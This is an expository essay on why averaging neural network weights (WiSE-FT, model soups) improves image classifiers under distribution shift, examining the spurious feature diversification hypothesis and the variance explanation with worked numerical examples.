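# Why averaging model weights helps under distribution shift, and the spurious feature explanation

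## Averaging weights and the gains to be explained

Weight averaging combines several neural networks into one. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts. If two networks have the same architecture, one can average each weight in the first with the corresponding weight in the second to get a new network of the same size. The new network is often more accurate than either original, and the advantage tends to be largest on test data unlike the training data. Researchers have documented this effect many times but still disagree about its cause.

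A distribution shift is a difference between the distributions that the training data and test data come from. Test data is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the training distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. For example, pencil sketches are OOD for a classifier trained on photographs.

Classifiers fail under shift largely because of the features they rely on. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a classifier for camels, cows and dogs. The animal's shape is an invariant feature because its relation to the label holds in every distribution under consideration. The background is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in training but whose relation to the label can change. If every camel in the training set stands on sand and every cow on grass, a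 classifier that relies on the background can mistake a dog on grass for a cow. Fur colour can mislead in the same way.

For each image, a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, so wider gaps between logits mean a more confident prediction.

Write $f(x, \theta)$ for the logits that a network with weights $\theta$ produces on an image $x$. Given two networks and a mixing coefficient $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, an output-space ensemble runs both networks and averages their logits:

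$$(1-\alpha)\, f(x, \theta_0) + \alpha\, f(x, \theta_1)$$

A weight-space ensemble averages the weights first and then runs a single network:

$$f\big(x,\ (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1\big)$$

The output-space ensemble needs two passes per image and the weight-space ensemble needs one, which is much of the practical appeal of averaging weights. (In an output average the network with larger logits also counts for more; a method called BANG tries to stop an overconfident model from dominating the average.)

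### The WiSE-FT procedure

The best-studied weight average combines a model with an earlier version of itself. Modern image classifiers are usually pre-trained on a very large and varied dataset and then fine-tuned, which means training continues from the pre-trained weights on labelled data for one task. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on pairs of images and captions from the web. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, and it can classify images without any fine-tuning, which is called zero-shot classification. CLIP encodes the image and one caption per class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and the predicted class is the one whose caption encoding best matches the image's.

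Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, makes it much better on ImageNet but often worse on shifted data. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) proposed a remedy called WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning).

1. Encode the class captions with the text encoder and use the encodings as the weights of a final classification layer. The pre-trained model, with weights $\theta_{pre}$, is now an ordinary classifier.
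2. Fine-tune all the weights on the labelled data, starting from $\theta_{pre}$, by minimising the usual cross-entropy loss. The default settings for CLIP were 10 passes through the data and a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$. Call the result $\theta_{ft}$.
3. Average the two sets of weights element by element:

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{pre} + \alpha\,\theta_{ft}$$

The averaged model is the pre-trained model at $\alpha = 0$ and the fine-tuned one at $\alpha = 1$. Trying another $\alpha$ requires no new training. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when one knows nothing about the test data. For the two CLIP models they examined most closely, mean accuracy on shifted data at $\alpha = 0.5$ was at most half a point below that at the best $\alpha$.

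A model soup averages the weights of several models fine-tuned separately from the same pre-trained weights, with different settings or random seeds. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduced a uniform version, which averages every model, and a greedy version, which adds models one at a time and keeps each only if accuracy on held-out data does not fall.

### Why most weight averages fail

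There is one case in which the two kinds of ensemble are the same thing. Suppose fine-tuning changes only the final layer $W$ and leaves the encoder $g$ alone, so that $f(x) = g(x)^\top W$. Then

$$g(x)^\top\big[(1-\alpha)W_0 + \alpha W_1\big] = (1-\alpha)\,g(x)^\top W_0 + \alpha\, g(x)^\top W_1,$$

and averaging weights is averaging outputs. Once the weights inside the encoder differ too, the equality breaks, and it can break completely.

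Two networks can compute the same function and still have a useless weight average, because they store the computation in different hidden units. Let $f(x) = v_1\,\mathrm{relu}(w_1 x) + v_2\,\mathrm{relu}(w_2 x)$, where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. With $w = (1, -1)$ and $v = (1, -1)$, the network computes $f(x) = x$. Swapping the two hidden units gives $w = (-1, 1)$ and $v = (-1, 1)$, which computes the same function. But averaging the two networks' weights gives $w = (0, 0)$ and $v = (0, 0)$, which outputs zero for every input, while averaging their outputs still gives $x$.

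Large networks do fail like this. As Wortsman and colleagues recount in the soups paper, Jonathan Frankle and colleagues trained pairs of networks from scratch on ImageNet, with the same initial weights but a different order of training examples, and found that the averaged network did no better than random guessing. When the two networks shared the first part of their training and then trained separately, the average lost no accuracy. Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues found the same for two models that started from the same pre-trained weights.

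The name for what these successful pairs have is linear mode connectivity, or linear connectivity for short: loss stays low along the straight line between the two networks' weights. WiSE-FT pairs appear to have it. For CLIP on ImageNet and five shifted test sets, Wortsman and colleagues observed that for every $\alpha$

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\theta(\alpha)) \ \geq\ (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_{pre}) + \alpha\,\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_{ft}).$$

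The right-hand side is the accuracy one would get by tossing a biased coin for each image to decide which model to use.

Linear connectivity is a precondition for a useful weight average, but I don't think it explains the gains. If accuracy were constant along the line, the inequality would hold and averaging would yield no gain.

The property also has limits. In the soups experiments, models fine-tuned at high learning rates often had a barrier of high error between them, and the greedy procedure tended to leave these models out.

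### The gains on ImageNet and its variants

Most of the evidence comes from five test sets that other researchers built as variants of ImageNet. The table describes them and gives the 2021 results for CLIP ViT-B/16, a mid-sized version of CLIP, with all layers fine-tuned on ImageNet and $\alpha = 0.5$.

| Test set | Contents | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Photographs, the ID test set | 68.3 | 81.3 | 81.7 |
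| ImageNet-V2 | A later re-creation of the ImageNet test set | 61.9 | 70.9 | 72.8 |
| ImageNet-R | Renditions such as paintings and sculptures, 200 classes | 77.6 | 65.6 | 78.7 |
| ImageNet Sketch | Sketches | 48.2 | 46.3 | 53.9 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in varied scenes, 113 classes shared with ImageNet | 53.0 | 49.6 | 57.3 |
| ImageNet-A | Natural photographs that an older network, ResNet-50, got wrong, 200 classes | 49.8 | 36.7 | 52.2 |
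| Mean of the five variants | | 58.1 | 53.8 | 63.0 |

Fine-tuning the zero-shot model raised its score by 13 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 4.3 points on the variants. Averaging the weights kept the ImageNet gain and raised the score on the variants to 4.9 points above the zero-shot model's.

The best $\alpha$ depends on the test set. Accuracy on ImageNet peaked at 82.6% with $\alpha$ between 0.65 and 0.75, while mean accuracy on the variants peaked at 63.5% with $\alpha$ at 0.4. Accuracy on ImageNet-V2, the variant most like ImageNet, was highest with $\alpha$ at 0.7, and accuracy on ImageNet-A was highest with $\alpha$ at 0.25 to 0.3.

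Gains from averaging are common, but $\alpha = 0.5$ did not guarantee them for other pre-trained models. On ImageNet, the average scored lower than the fine-tuned model for ALIGN, a Google model similar to CLIP (86.3 against 88.2), and for a large vision transformer pre-trained on Google's JFT dataset (82.9 against 85.4). For BASIC-L, the strongest zero-shot model in the study, the average scored 83.4 on the variants, below the zero-shot model's 84.1. An $\alpha$ of 0.1 to 0.2 raised the average's score to 85.0.

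### Where WiSE-FT stands in 2026

WiSE-FT is still a competitive baseline after five years. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, May 2026) compares it with newer methods on the same CLIP ViT-B/16. The paper's own method, SAE-FT, uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal representation as a short list of active features from a large dictionary. During fine-tuning, SAE-FT penalises the model for activating features that the original model did not activate on the same image.

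Averaged over four variants, excluding ObjectNet, SAE-FT scored 64.6 and WiSE-FT scored 64.4. StarFT, which also fine-tunes the text encoder, scored 64.4 as well. The newer methods have a clearer lead on ImageNet itself, where SAE-FT and StarFT both scored 82.9 and WiSE-FT scored 81.7.

This table understates the benefit of averaging, because Morelli and colleagues copied the WiSE-FT row from the 2021 paper and the plain fine-tuning row from a different one. The two fine-tuned models have the same ImageNet accuracy, 81.3, but the one in the table averages 59.1 on the four variants, while the one actually used to make the WiSE-FT model averages 54.9. Comparing the table's rows gives a benefit of 5.3 points, when it was really 9.5. Such gaps between fine-tuned models are not unusual. In the 2021 experiments, a tenfold change in learning rate moved ImageNet accuracy by 0.3 points and accuracy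 under shift by as much as 8.

The same 2026 paper reports a weaker result for WiSE-FT on iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife photographs from camera traps in different places. WiSE-FT scored 30.8 OOD at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 33.1 at the best $\alpha$, 0.8, while plain fine-tuning scored 35.6 (the metric is macro F1, which weights all species equally). The original paper had reported a rise from 39.9 to 46.1 on iWildCam with a larger CLIP model. The fine-tuning scores were again copied from elsewhere, and they probably do not describe the fine-tuned model that WiSE-FT averaged. If they did, $\alpha = 1$ would have beaten the supposedly optimal 0.8 both ID and OOD. The result is a reason for caution about datasets on which the zero-shot model is weak (it scored 11.0 here), but it cannot show that averaging made a particular model worse.

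### What an explanation has to cover

Any explanation of why weight averaging helps has to account for three facts: the gains are larger out of distribution than in distribution, the averaged model can outperform both of the models it was made from, and averaging weights sometimes works better than averaging outputs. Each of these is somewhat more complicated than this summary suggests.

Whether the gain from averaging is larger out of distribution can depend on the baseline. The ViT-B/16 average beat its better parent by 0.4 points on ImageNet and 4.9 on the variants. But the parents were 13 points apart on ImageNet and only 4.3 apart on the variants, and it is hard to beat the better parent when the other is much worse. Measured against the mean of the two parents' accuracies, the gains were nearly equal, at 6.9 points on ImageNet and about 7 on the variants.

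Soups allow a fairer comparison, since their ingredients tend to be about equally good ID. Buades and Lisani (2026), in *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging*, averaged two fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 models that scored 78.2 and 78.4 on ImageNet. The average scored 79.0, a gain of 0.6 over the better one. On the mean of ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch, it scored 43.6 against 41.3 and 41.9, a gain of 1.7. The OOD gain is still larger in points, but averaging removed similar shares of the errors (2.6% ID and 3.0% OOD). These results come from a single pair of models. The soup also stayed well below the pre-trained model's 47.2 on those variants, so averaging recovered only part of the accuracy lost in fine-tuning.

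The average beats both parents on all six test sets in the table above. A model that only matched the better parent on each test set could not do this. Much of the gain might come from following whichever parent is right on each image, but some of it cannot be explained this way. Lin and colleagues found many images that both parents get wrong and the average gets right, which they call FalseFalseTrue.

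The comparison with output averages is the least settled of the three. In the soups paper, Wortsman and colleagues averaged random pairs of fine-tuned CLIP models both ways. The output-space ensemble was often slightly better on ImageNet and the weight average often slightly better on the variants. With all 72 models from their search, the results were these:

| Method | ImageNet | Mean of the five variants |
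|---|---|---|
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Output-space ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Greedy output-space ensemble | 81.90 | 49.44 |

 

On the variants, the uniform soup scores 0.7 points higher than the plain output-space ensemble (51.45 against 50.77), and the greedy soup scores 1.3 points higher than the greedy ensemble (50.75 against 49.44). The greedy soup and the plain ensemble score almost the same. Each greedy method selects its own models, so the greedy comparison is not between averages of the same models. At high learning rates, output averages do better than soups.

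Averaging outputs already provides a good part of the gain from averaging weights. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned only the final layer of CLIP ViT-B/16, in which case averaging weights is equivalent to averaging outputs. The halfway average scored 61.0 on the variants, while the two models being averaged scored 58.4 and 57.2. Wortsman and colleagues also averaged the outputs of a larger zero-shot CLIP and an EfficientNet, which has a different architecture and was trained separately. These two models scored 73.3 and 62.3 on the variants, and the ensemble scored 75.9. An ensemble can therefore beat both of its models under shift without shared weights, and an explanation that applies only to weight averages would not cover these cases.

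### Why worst-case theory does not predict the gains

The best-known theory of OOD generalisation does little to explain the gains from weight averaging. In this theory, a model should rely on invariant features and discard spurious ones. Invariant risk minimisation, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, tries to achieve this by using training data from several environments to find a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in all of them. Such a representation excludes the background if the background's relation to the label varies between environments.

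Theorists in this tradition judge a model by its performance on the most damaging test distribution that their assumptions allow. Lin and colleagues point out that a model relying on spurious features can fail badly by that standard, and that an average of two such models may still rely on them and fail as well.

A small calculation shows how a model can improve without improving its worst case. Take two classes, and define a model's margin as the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the wrong one, so a positive margin means a correct answer. Suppose two models have margins $1 + 2s_1$ and $1 + 2s_2$. The 1 comes from an invariant feature that both use. Each $s$ represents a different spurious feature and equals $+1$ when that feature points to the correct class and $-1$ when it points to the wrong one. Averaging the two models' outputs gives a margin of $1 + s_1 + s_2$.

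In the worst case, both spurious features point the wrong way on every image, so all three margins are $-1$ and all three models are always wrong. Suppose instead that each feature misleads on 30% of images, independently of the other. Each parent then errs on 30% of images, but the average errs only when both features mislead at once, which happens on $0.3 \times 0.3 = 9\%$ of images. The three models look equal under worst-case analysis, even though the average makes less than a third as many errors here as either parent. This benefit depends on independence. If the two features always mislead together, the average errs on 30% of images, like its parents.

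WiSE-FT also has no step that looks for invariant features; it only fine-tunes on one labelled dataset and averages weights. Lin and colleagues report that methods that do look for invariant features have performed unsatisfactorily on real-world datasets, possibly because they need many training environments and strong regularisation and are hard to optimise.

These results don't refute the worst-case theory, because the ImageNet variants measure average accuracy under shifts that nobody chose to defeat the model being tested. ImageNet-A comes closest to an adversarial test, since it contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. But ResNet-50 is a different network from the CLIP models, and the averaged CLIP model still scored 2.4 points higher on ImageNet-A than the better of the two models that were averaged.

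## The observation behind the spurious feature view

The spurious feature explanation began when Lin and colleagues tried to find which images account for the gain from WiSE-FT. They compared the pre-trained, fine-tuned and averaged CLIP models image by image on ImageNet and its five variants.

### Sorting images into eight groups

Each of the three models is either right or wrong about an image, which gives eight groups of images. Each group has a three-letter label, with T for right and F for wrong, in the order pre-trained, fine-tuned, averaged. For example, TFT contains the images that only the fine-tuned model gets wrong, and FFT (FalseFalseTrue) contains those that only the averaged model gets right. Two-letter labels (TT, TF, FT, FF) describe only the pre-trained and fine-tuned models.

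A natural guess is that averaging helps on TF and FT images, where the parent that is right can correct the one that is wrong. To see how much of the gain comes from there, Lin and colleagues defined a measure called ImproveContri. For a set of images $G$ within a dataset $D$,

$$\mathrm{ImproveContri}(G) = \frac{C_{avg}(G) - \max\{C_{pre}(G),\ C_{ft}(G)\}}{|D|},$$

where $C$ is the number of images in $G$ that a model gets right. In their illustration, $D$ has 1,000 images and $G$ has 200. The pre-trained model gets 120 of the 200 right, the fine-tuned model 118 and the averaged model 130. The average beats the better parent by 10 images, which adds 10/1,000 = 1.0 percentage points to accuracy on the whole dataset.

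They apply the measure to two sets, TF+FT (exactly one parent is right) and TT+FF (both are right or both are wrong). The illustration fits neither. On 200 images where exactly one parent is right, the parents' scores must sum to 200, and 120 + 118 is 238. On TT+FF the parents' scores must be equal. Here is a version with invented counts that fills all eight groups and keeps the 120 and the 130:

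| Parents | Images | Average right | Average wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| TT (both right) | 500 | 495 | 5 |
| TF (only pre-trained right) | 120 | 75 | 45 |
| FT (only fine-tuned right) | 80 | 55 | 25 |
| FF (both wrong) | 300 | 25 | 275 |

The pre-trained model gets 620 images right, the fine-tuned model 580 and the average 650, so the overall gain is 3.0 points. On TF+FT, the average gets 130 right and the better parent 120, which contributes 1.0 point of that gain. On TT+FF, the average gets 520 right and each parent 500, which contributes the other 2.0 points.

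The two contributions add up to the overall gain, and they always will. Both parents have the same score on TT+FF, so whichever parent is better on TF+FT is also better on the whole dataset. The contribution of TT+FF also has a simple form. The average gains the FFT images and loses the TTF images, so

$$\mathrm{ImproveContri}(TT{+}FF) = \frac{N_{FFT} - N_{TTF}}{|D|},$$

which is (25 − 5)/1,000 in the example.

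### The subtraction in the FalseFalseTrue ratio

In their main text, Lin and colleagues define the FalseFalseTrue ratio as the number of FFT images divided by the size of the dataset, which would be 2.5% in the invented example. But they explain in their appendix that the ratio they plot is ImproveContri(TT+FF), which subtracts the number of TTF images from the number of FFT images before dividing. That would be 2.0% in the example. On the real datasets, TTF makes up about 0.5% of images, with little variation between datasets.

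The subtraction corrects for a difference between averaging weights and averaging outputs. Averaging outputs can never produce a TTF image, because if both parents give the true class the highest logit, so does the mean of their logits. Averaging weights can produce one only because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Lin and colleagues treat these flips as random, assume that the same randomness turns some wrong answers into right ones, and use the TTF count to estimate how many.

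This correction is rough. The CLIP ViT-B/16 models in the previous section have accuracies of 68.3% and 81.3% on ImageNet, so both parents must be right on at least 49.6% of the images. On ImageNet-A their accuracies are 49.8% and 36.7%, so both can be right on at most 36.7%. If the TT images that the average misclassifies make up 0.5% of each dataset, they are at most about 1.0% of the TT images on ImageNet and at least about 1.4% on ImageNet-A. The flips are apparently more common on harder images, and FF images may be harder still. But a random flip away from one wrong class will often land on another wrong class, so the correction could be too small or too large.

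The subtraction is still useful because, whatever causes the flips, FFT minus TTF is the net amount that TT+FF images contribute to accuracy.

### The size of the effect

TT+FF contributed substantially on all six datasets, and the FFT group was much larger than the TTF group, especially out of distribution. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, the contribution of TT+FF was larger than the overall gain. Since the contributions of TT+FF and TF+FT add up to the overall gain, TF+FT contributed negatively on those two datasets.

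The paper is inconsistent about where this happened. One appendix gives ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch as examples of datasets with a negative TF+FT contribution, and another gives ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The published accuracies help to decide between them:

| Test set | Gain over the better parent | Pre-trained accuracy minus fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.4 | −13.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.9 | −9.0 |
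| ImageNet-R | 1.1 | 12.0 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| ObjectNet | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.4 | 13.1 |

TF+FT could contribute negatively on ImageNet Sketch only if the net FalseFalseTrue ratio exceeded the gain there, which at 5.7% is the largest in the table. The main text lists only ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A as datasets where the ratio exceeds the gain, so "ImageNet Sketch" is probably a mistake for "ImageNet-A".

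The last column also suggests why those two datasets stand out. ImproveContri compares the average with the better parent, and on ImageNet-R the pre-trained model is alone in being right on 12 points more of the dataset than the fine-tuned model is. An average that divides its loyalty between the parents will find that hard to match. In the invented example, suppose that the average got only 110 of the 200 TF+FT images right. It would beat a coin toss between the parents, which gets 100, and its contribution would still be −1.0 points. (Lin and colleagues blame the negative values on an overconfident fine-tuned model that dominates the average.)

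The gains also give a minimum for the number of FFT images, which both parents got wrong and the average got right. The net ratio on ImageNet-R must be above 1.1%. Adding back the 0.5% gives at least 1.6% of 30,000 images, or about 480. The same sum gives at least 2.9% on ImageNet-A. These figures assume that the models used for the count had the published accuracies.

### A brown dog on grass

Lin and colleagues explain FalseFalseTrue using the camels, cows and dogs from the previous section. In the training images, camels stand on sand and have brown fur, cows stand on grass and have dotted fur, and dogs stand on a floor and have black fur. One model learns shape and background, and the other learns shape and fur. Both classify these images correctly.

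The test image is a brown dog on grass. With logits in the order dog, cow, camel:

- The background model outputs (0.4, 0.6, 0). Shape supports dog, but grass supports cow more strongly.
- The fur model outputs (0.4, 0, 0.6). Shape supports dog, but brown fur supports camel more strongly.
- The average is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and the prediction is dog.

Both parent models are wrong by a margin of 0.2, but their average is right by a margin of 0.1. Averaging preserves the support for dog because both models share it. Each spurious cue is in only one model, so averaging halves it, and the two halved cues support different classes.

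If shape contributes $a$ to the logits and each misleading cue contributes $b$, both parent models are wrong when $b > a$, and their average is right when $b < 2a$. So averaging corrects the error only if $b$ is between $a$ and $2a$. With $a = 0.4$, a cue that contributes 0.9 would make the average wrong too.

It also depends on the cues disagreeing. Suppose that shape always adds 0.4 to dog and that each cue adds 0.6 to the class it accompanied in training. The averaged logits for a dog with every combination of background and fur are then:

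| | Black fur | Dotted fur | Brown fur |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Floor** | (1.0, 0, 0) right | (0.7, 0.3, 0) right | (0.7, 0, 0.3) right |
| **Grass** | (0.7, 0.3, 0) right | (0.4, 0.6, 0) wrong | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) right |
| **Sand** | (0.7, 0, 0.3) right | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) right | (0.4, 0, 0.6) wrong |

Each parent is right in three of the nine cases: the background model when the dog is on a floor, and the fur model when its fur is black. The average is right in seven, failing only when both cues point to the same wrong animal. If all nine cases are equally common, averaging raises accuracy by 4/9 over either parent. Cases where exactly one parent is right (TF+FT) contribute 2/9, and cases where both parents are wrong but the average is right (FalseFalseTrue) contribute the other 2/9.

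### The diversification hypothesis

Lin and colleagues argue that, in general, two related models learn different subsets of the spurious features in the training data. Under a distribution shift, these features mislead the models, but they tend to do so towards different wrong classes. The average uses both subsets, and "incorporating a large number of diverse spurious features weakens their individual contributions", so they rarely give any one wrong class enough support to outweigh the invariant features. As evidence that the two models and their average use different features, Lin and colleagues present heat maps made with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the image regions behind a prediction.

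Other researchers had already proposed that averaged models benefit from varied features. According to Lin and colleagues, these earlier accounts either did not separate invariant features from spurious ones or considered only invariant features that a single model might have missed. Their new claim is that adding more spurious features can itself reduce errors.

They present this as a challenge to the usual aim of learning invariant features and discarding the rest. It challenges that aim only as a practical strategy and does not show that using spurious features is better than using none. In the dog example, a model that used only shape would output (0.4, 0, 0) and get all nine cases right, while the average gets seven right. The average improves on two flawed models, which matters because ordinary training produces flawed models.

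### Rescues without spurious features

The hypothesis predicts FalseFalseTrue images, but their existence is weak evidence for it because other causes also produce them. This is easiest to see with output averages, which Lin and colleagues also use at this stage of the argument, treating them as similar to weight averages.

With more than two classes, a model's margin is the logit of the true class minus the highest logit among the wrong ones. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the parents' margins, and let $a_k$ and $b_k$ be the logits they give to wrong class $k$. The margin of the average is

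$$m_{avg} = \frac{m_1 + m_2}{2} + \left[\frac{\max_k a_k + \max_k b_k}{2} - \max_k \frac{a_k + b_k}{2}\right].$$

The bracket is never negative. It is zero when both parents score the same wrong class highest, and it grows as their scores favour different wrong classes more strongly. For the brown dog on grass, the mean margin is −0.2 and the bracket is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so the output average has a margin of 0.1. When the parents' mean margin is negative, the output average still classifies the image correctly if the bracket is larger than the shortfall. This happens when the true class is a close second in both models and they rank different wrong classes first, whatever the reason for that difference.

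*Which Models Work Well Together?* derives a similar condition in a setting with no spurious features. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) is about choosing teams of language models for multiple-choice questions. It considers questions on which every member is wrong and the true answer is every member's second choice. Suppose each member gives probability $a$ to the true answer, a larger probability $b$ to its favourite wrong answer and $c$ to each of the others. If a fraction $v_r$ of the members favour wrong answer $r$, the averaged probability of $r$ is

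$$v_r b + (1 - v_r)c = c + (b - c)v_r,$$

and the team recovers the true answer if $a$ exceeds this for every $r$. With four choices and $a = 0.35$, $b = 0.45$ and $c = 0.10$, two members with different favourites give each of those answers 0.275, and the true answer wins. If they share a favourite, it gets 0.45 and the true answer loses.

Two image classifiers could err in different directions for several reasons, one of which is chance. Suppose both models recognise shape, but quirks in its training make each one also add 0.6 to the logit of a class that is effectively random for any given image. The logits and rescues are then the same as in the nine-case table, even though neither model uses background or fur.

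Another possibility is that the models have learned different, incomplete invariant features. Suppose that, for a photograph of a dog, one model relies on ears, which leave dog and cow nearly tied, and outputs (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) for dog, cow and camel. The other relies on legs, which leave dog and camel nearly tied, and outputs (0.45, 0.05, 0.50). Both models are wrong, but their average, (0.45, 0.275, 0.275), is right. Averaging works here because it draws on more reliable evidence, which is close to the older explanation that Lin and colleagues set aside.

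The larger FalseFalseTrue (FFT) ratios out of distribution are also inconclusive. The spurious feature view predicts them, since background and fur match the label in training but not under shift. But an image counts toward the ratio only if both parent models get it wrong, and such images can be more common on the variants. They make up at most 18.7% of ImageNet, because the fine-tuned model gets the rest right, but up to 51.8% of ImageNet Sketch. The ratio could therefore be higher on the variants even if accidental errors accounted for every correction. A fairer comparison would divide FFT by FF, the share of images both models get wrong, to give the fraction of those errors that averaging corrects.

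### The case of two classes

With only two classes, an output average can never correctly classify an image that both parents get wrong. There is only one wrong class, so both parents predict it and the bracket in the formula is zero. The margin of the average is then the mean of two negative margins, so it is also negative. The same is true for any mixing coefficient $\alpha$.

Adding more models does not change this. *Are Ensembles Getting Better all the Time?* (2023) shows that in the two-class case, under some regularity conditions, a growing ensemble eventually improves on an example if the expected margin of a member on that example is positive, and eventually gets worse if it is negative.

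Yet diversifying spurious features can help a lot with two classes. In the previous section's two-class calculation, both parents were right on 49% of images, exactly one was right on 42%, and both were wrong on 9%. The average was right whenever at least one parent was, and wrong on the rest. All of the 21-point gain therefore came from images that exactly one parent got right (TF+FT), and there were no FalseFalseTrue images.

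So FalseFalseTrue cases and spurious feature diversification can each occur without the other. The number of these cases cannot measure how much diversification contributes to the gains from averaging, because it includes images that averaging corrects for other reasons and leaves out the benefit on images that one of the individual models already got right.

Weight averages are an exception to the two-class rule. Suppose a network has one weight $u$ in the first layer and one weight $v$ in the second, so its margin on input $x$ is $vux$. Two parents with $(u, v) = (-1, 3)$ and $(3, -1)$ both have a margin of −3 at $x = 1$, but averaging their weights gives $(1, 1)$ and a margin of +1. This is an extreme case, because the average reverses a function that both parents compute, and such reversals would probably be less common between models with good linear connectivity. But some FFT images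 in the WiSE-FT count may have arisen this way. The TTF images show that weight averaging and output averaging sometimes give different predictions.

### A control for the cause

A simple check would be to average the outputs of the same two models, instead of their weights, and count FalseFalseTrue cases again. If an error is corrected only when the weights are averaged, the correction depends on the network's non-linearity. The other corrections would still need a cause, and finding it requires changing the spurious features while keeping the animal the same.

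The nine-case table could serve as the design. An experimenter could cut dogs out of photographs, paste them onto different backgrounds and recolour their fur, and include a plain grey background and a neutral coat as controls. If the spurious feature view is right:

1. On grass with brown fur, the parents should err towards cow and camel respectively, and the average should often be right.
2. On grass with dotted fur, both parents should err towards cow, and the average should rarely be right.
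3. With a neutral background and coat, most of the parents' errors should disappear, and the rescues with them.

If random errors or incomplete invariant features were responsible for the rescues, the rescues should persist when the cues are neutral, and the parents' wrong answers should depend little on the background or fur. The comparison would have to use images on which the parents are wrong by similar margins, because changing the background might alter the rescue rate just by making the errors smaller.

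In practice, it is difficult to know which cues to change. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that on real datasets it is hard to identify how much a model relies on invariant or spurious features. They also built synthetic images of digits surrounded by coloured patches, in which they set the number of spurious features, but they could not control that number when they computed their FalseFalseTrue count on ImageNet and its variants.

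## The view that averaging reduces variance or finds flat minima

The previous section gave random errors as one possible cause of FalseFalseTrue images. In the variance view, averaging helps mainly by cancelling such errors. A network's predictions depend on random details of training, such as the order of the images, and averaging makes them depend less on any one of these details.

Random variation in training matters a great deal under distribution shift. *Ensemble of Averages* (Arpit, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes OOD performance as chaotic because it changes with the random seed and even between checkpoints of a single run. Averaging checkpoints made ID validation accuracy a better guide to OOD accuracy.

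In *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) used the variance view to build a theory of averaging under shift. Their method, DiWA, fine-tunes one pre-trained network many times with different settings and averages the weights, much like a model soup. They argued against the explanation in *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) that averaging helps by finding flat minima, regions of weight space where small changes to the weights barely change the loss.

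### The error of an average of M models

Take a network that outputs one number $f(x)$, a target $y$, and squared error as the loss. Let $\bar f(x)$ be the mean prediction over all the ways training might have gone, including different training samples, seeds and settings. The expected error of a single model is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f)^2\big] = \underbrace{(y-\bar f)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\bar f)^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

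The cross term vanishes because $f - \bar f$ has mean zero.

Now average the outputs of $M$ models from the same distribution of training procedures. The mean prediction is still $\bar f$, so the bias does not change. The variance of the average is a sum over all pairs of models divided by $M^2$. The sum has $M$ terms that pair a model with itself and $M(M-1)$ terms that pair different models, so the variance becomes

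$$\frac{1}{M^2}\big[M\,\mathrm{var} + M(M-1)\,\mathrm{cov}\big] = \frac{1}{M}\mathrm{var} + \frac{M-1}{M}\mathrm{cov}.$$

The covariance, cov, measures how far two models deviate from $\bar f$ in the same direction. If all the models are identical, the covariance equals the variance and averaging doesn't help.

The last step goes from outputs to weights. Let $\Delta_m$ be the difference between model $m$'s weights and the averaged weights $\theta_{avg}$. For small differences,

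$$f(x,\theta_m) = f(x,\theta_{avg}) + \nabla f \cdot \Delta_m + O(\|\Delta_m\|^2).$$

The $\Delta_m$ sum to zero, so the gradient terms cancel when one averages over the models. The weight average and the output average therefore differ only by terms of order $\Delta^2$, and the full result is

$$\text{expected error} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\mathrm{var} + \frac{M-1}{M}\mathrm{cov} + O(\bar\Delta^2),$$

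averaged over test images. Ramé and colleagues call the last term locality. For a one-weight "network" $f = \theta^2$ with parents at $\theta = 0.9$ and $1.1$, averaging the weights gives 1 and averaging the outputs gives 1.01. With parents at 0.8 and 1.2 the output average is 1.04, so doubling the distance quadruples the gap.

### How a shift changes each term

Ramé and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift. In a diversity shift, the distribution of inputs changes, as when a model trained on photographs is tested on sketches. In a correlation shift, the probability of each label given the input changes. They argue that diversity shift increases variance and correlation shift increases bias.

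For the variance they assume a very wide network, which behaves like a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty depends on how similar a new input is to the training inputs. Call the similarity $K(x,x')$. If each training image has similarity $\lambda$ to itself and almost none to the others, the variance at a test image is approximately

$$\mathrm{var}(x) = K(x,x) - \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i K(x,x_i)^2.$$

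With $\lambda = K(x,x) = 1$ and two training images, a test image with similarity 0.6 to each has variance $1 - 0.72 = 0.28$. At similarity 0.2 the variance is 0.92. Training constrains the predictions less on unfamiliar images, so different runs disagree more there.

To analyze the bias, they assume the mean model is nearly correct on inputs that occur in training. The remaining bias then comes from inputs whose correct label has changed and inputs that never occurred in training.

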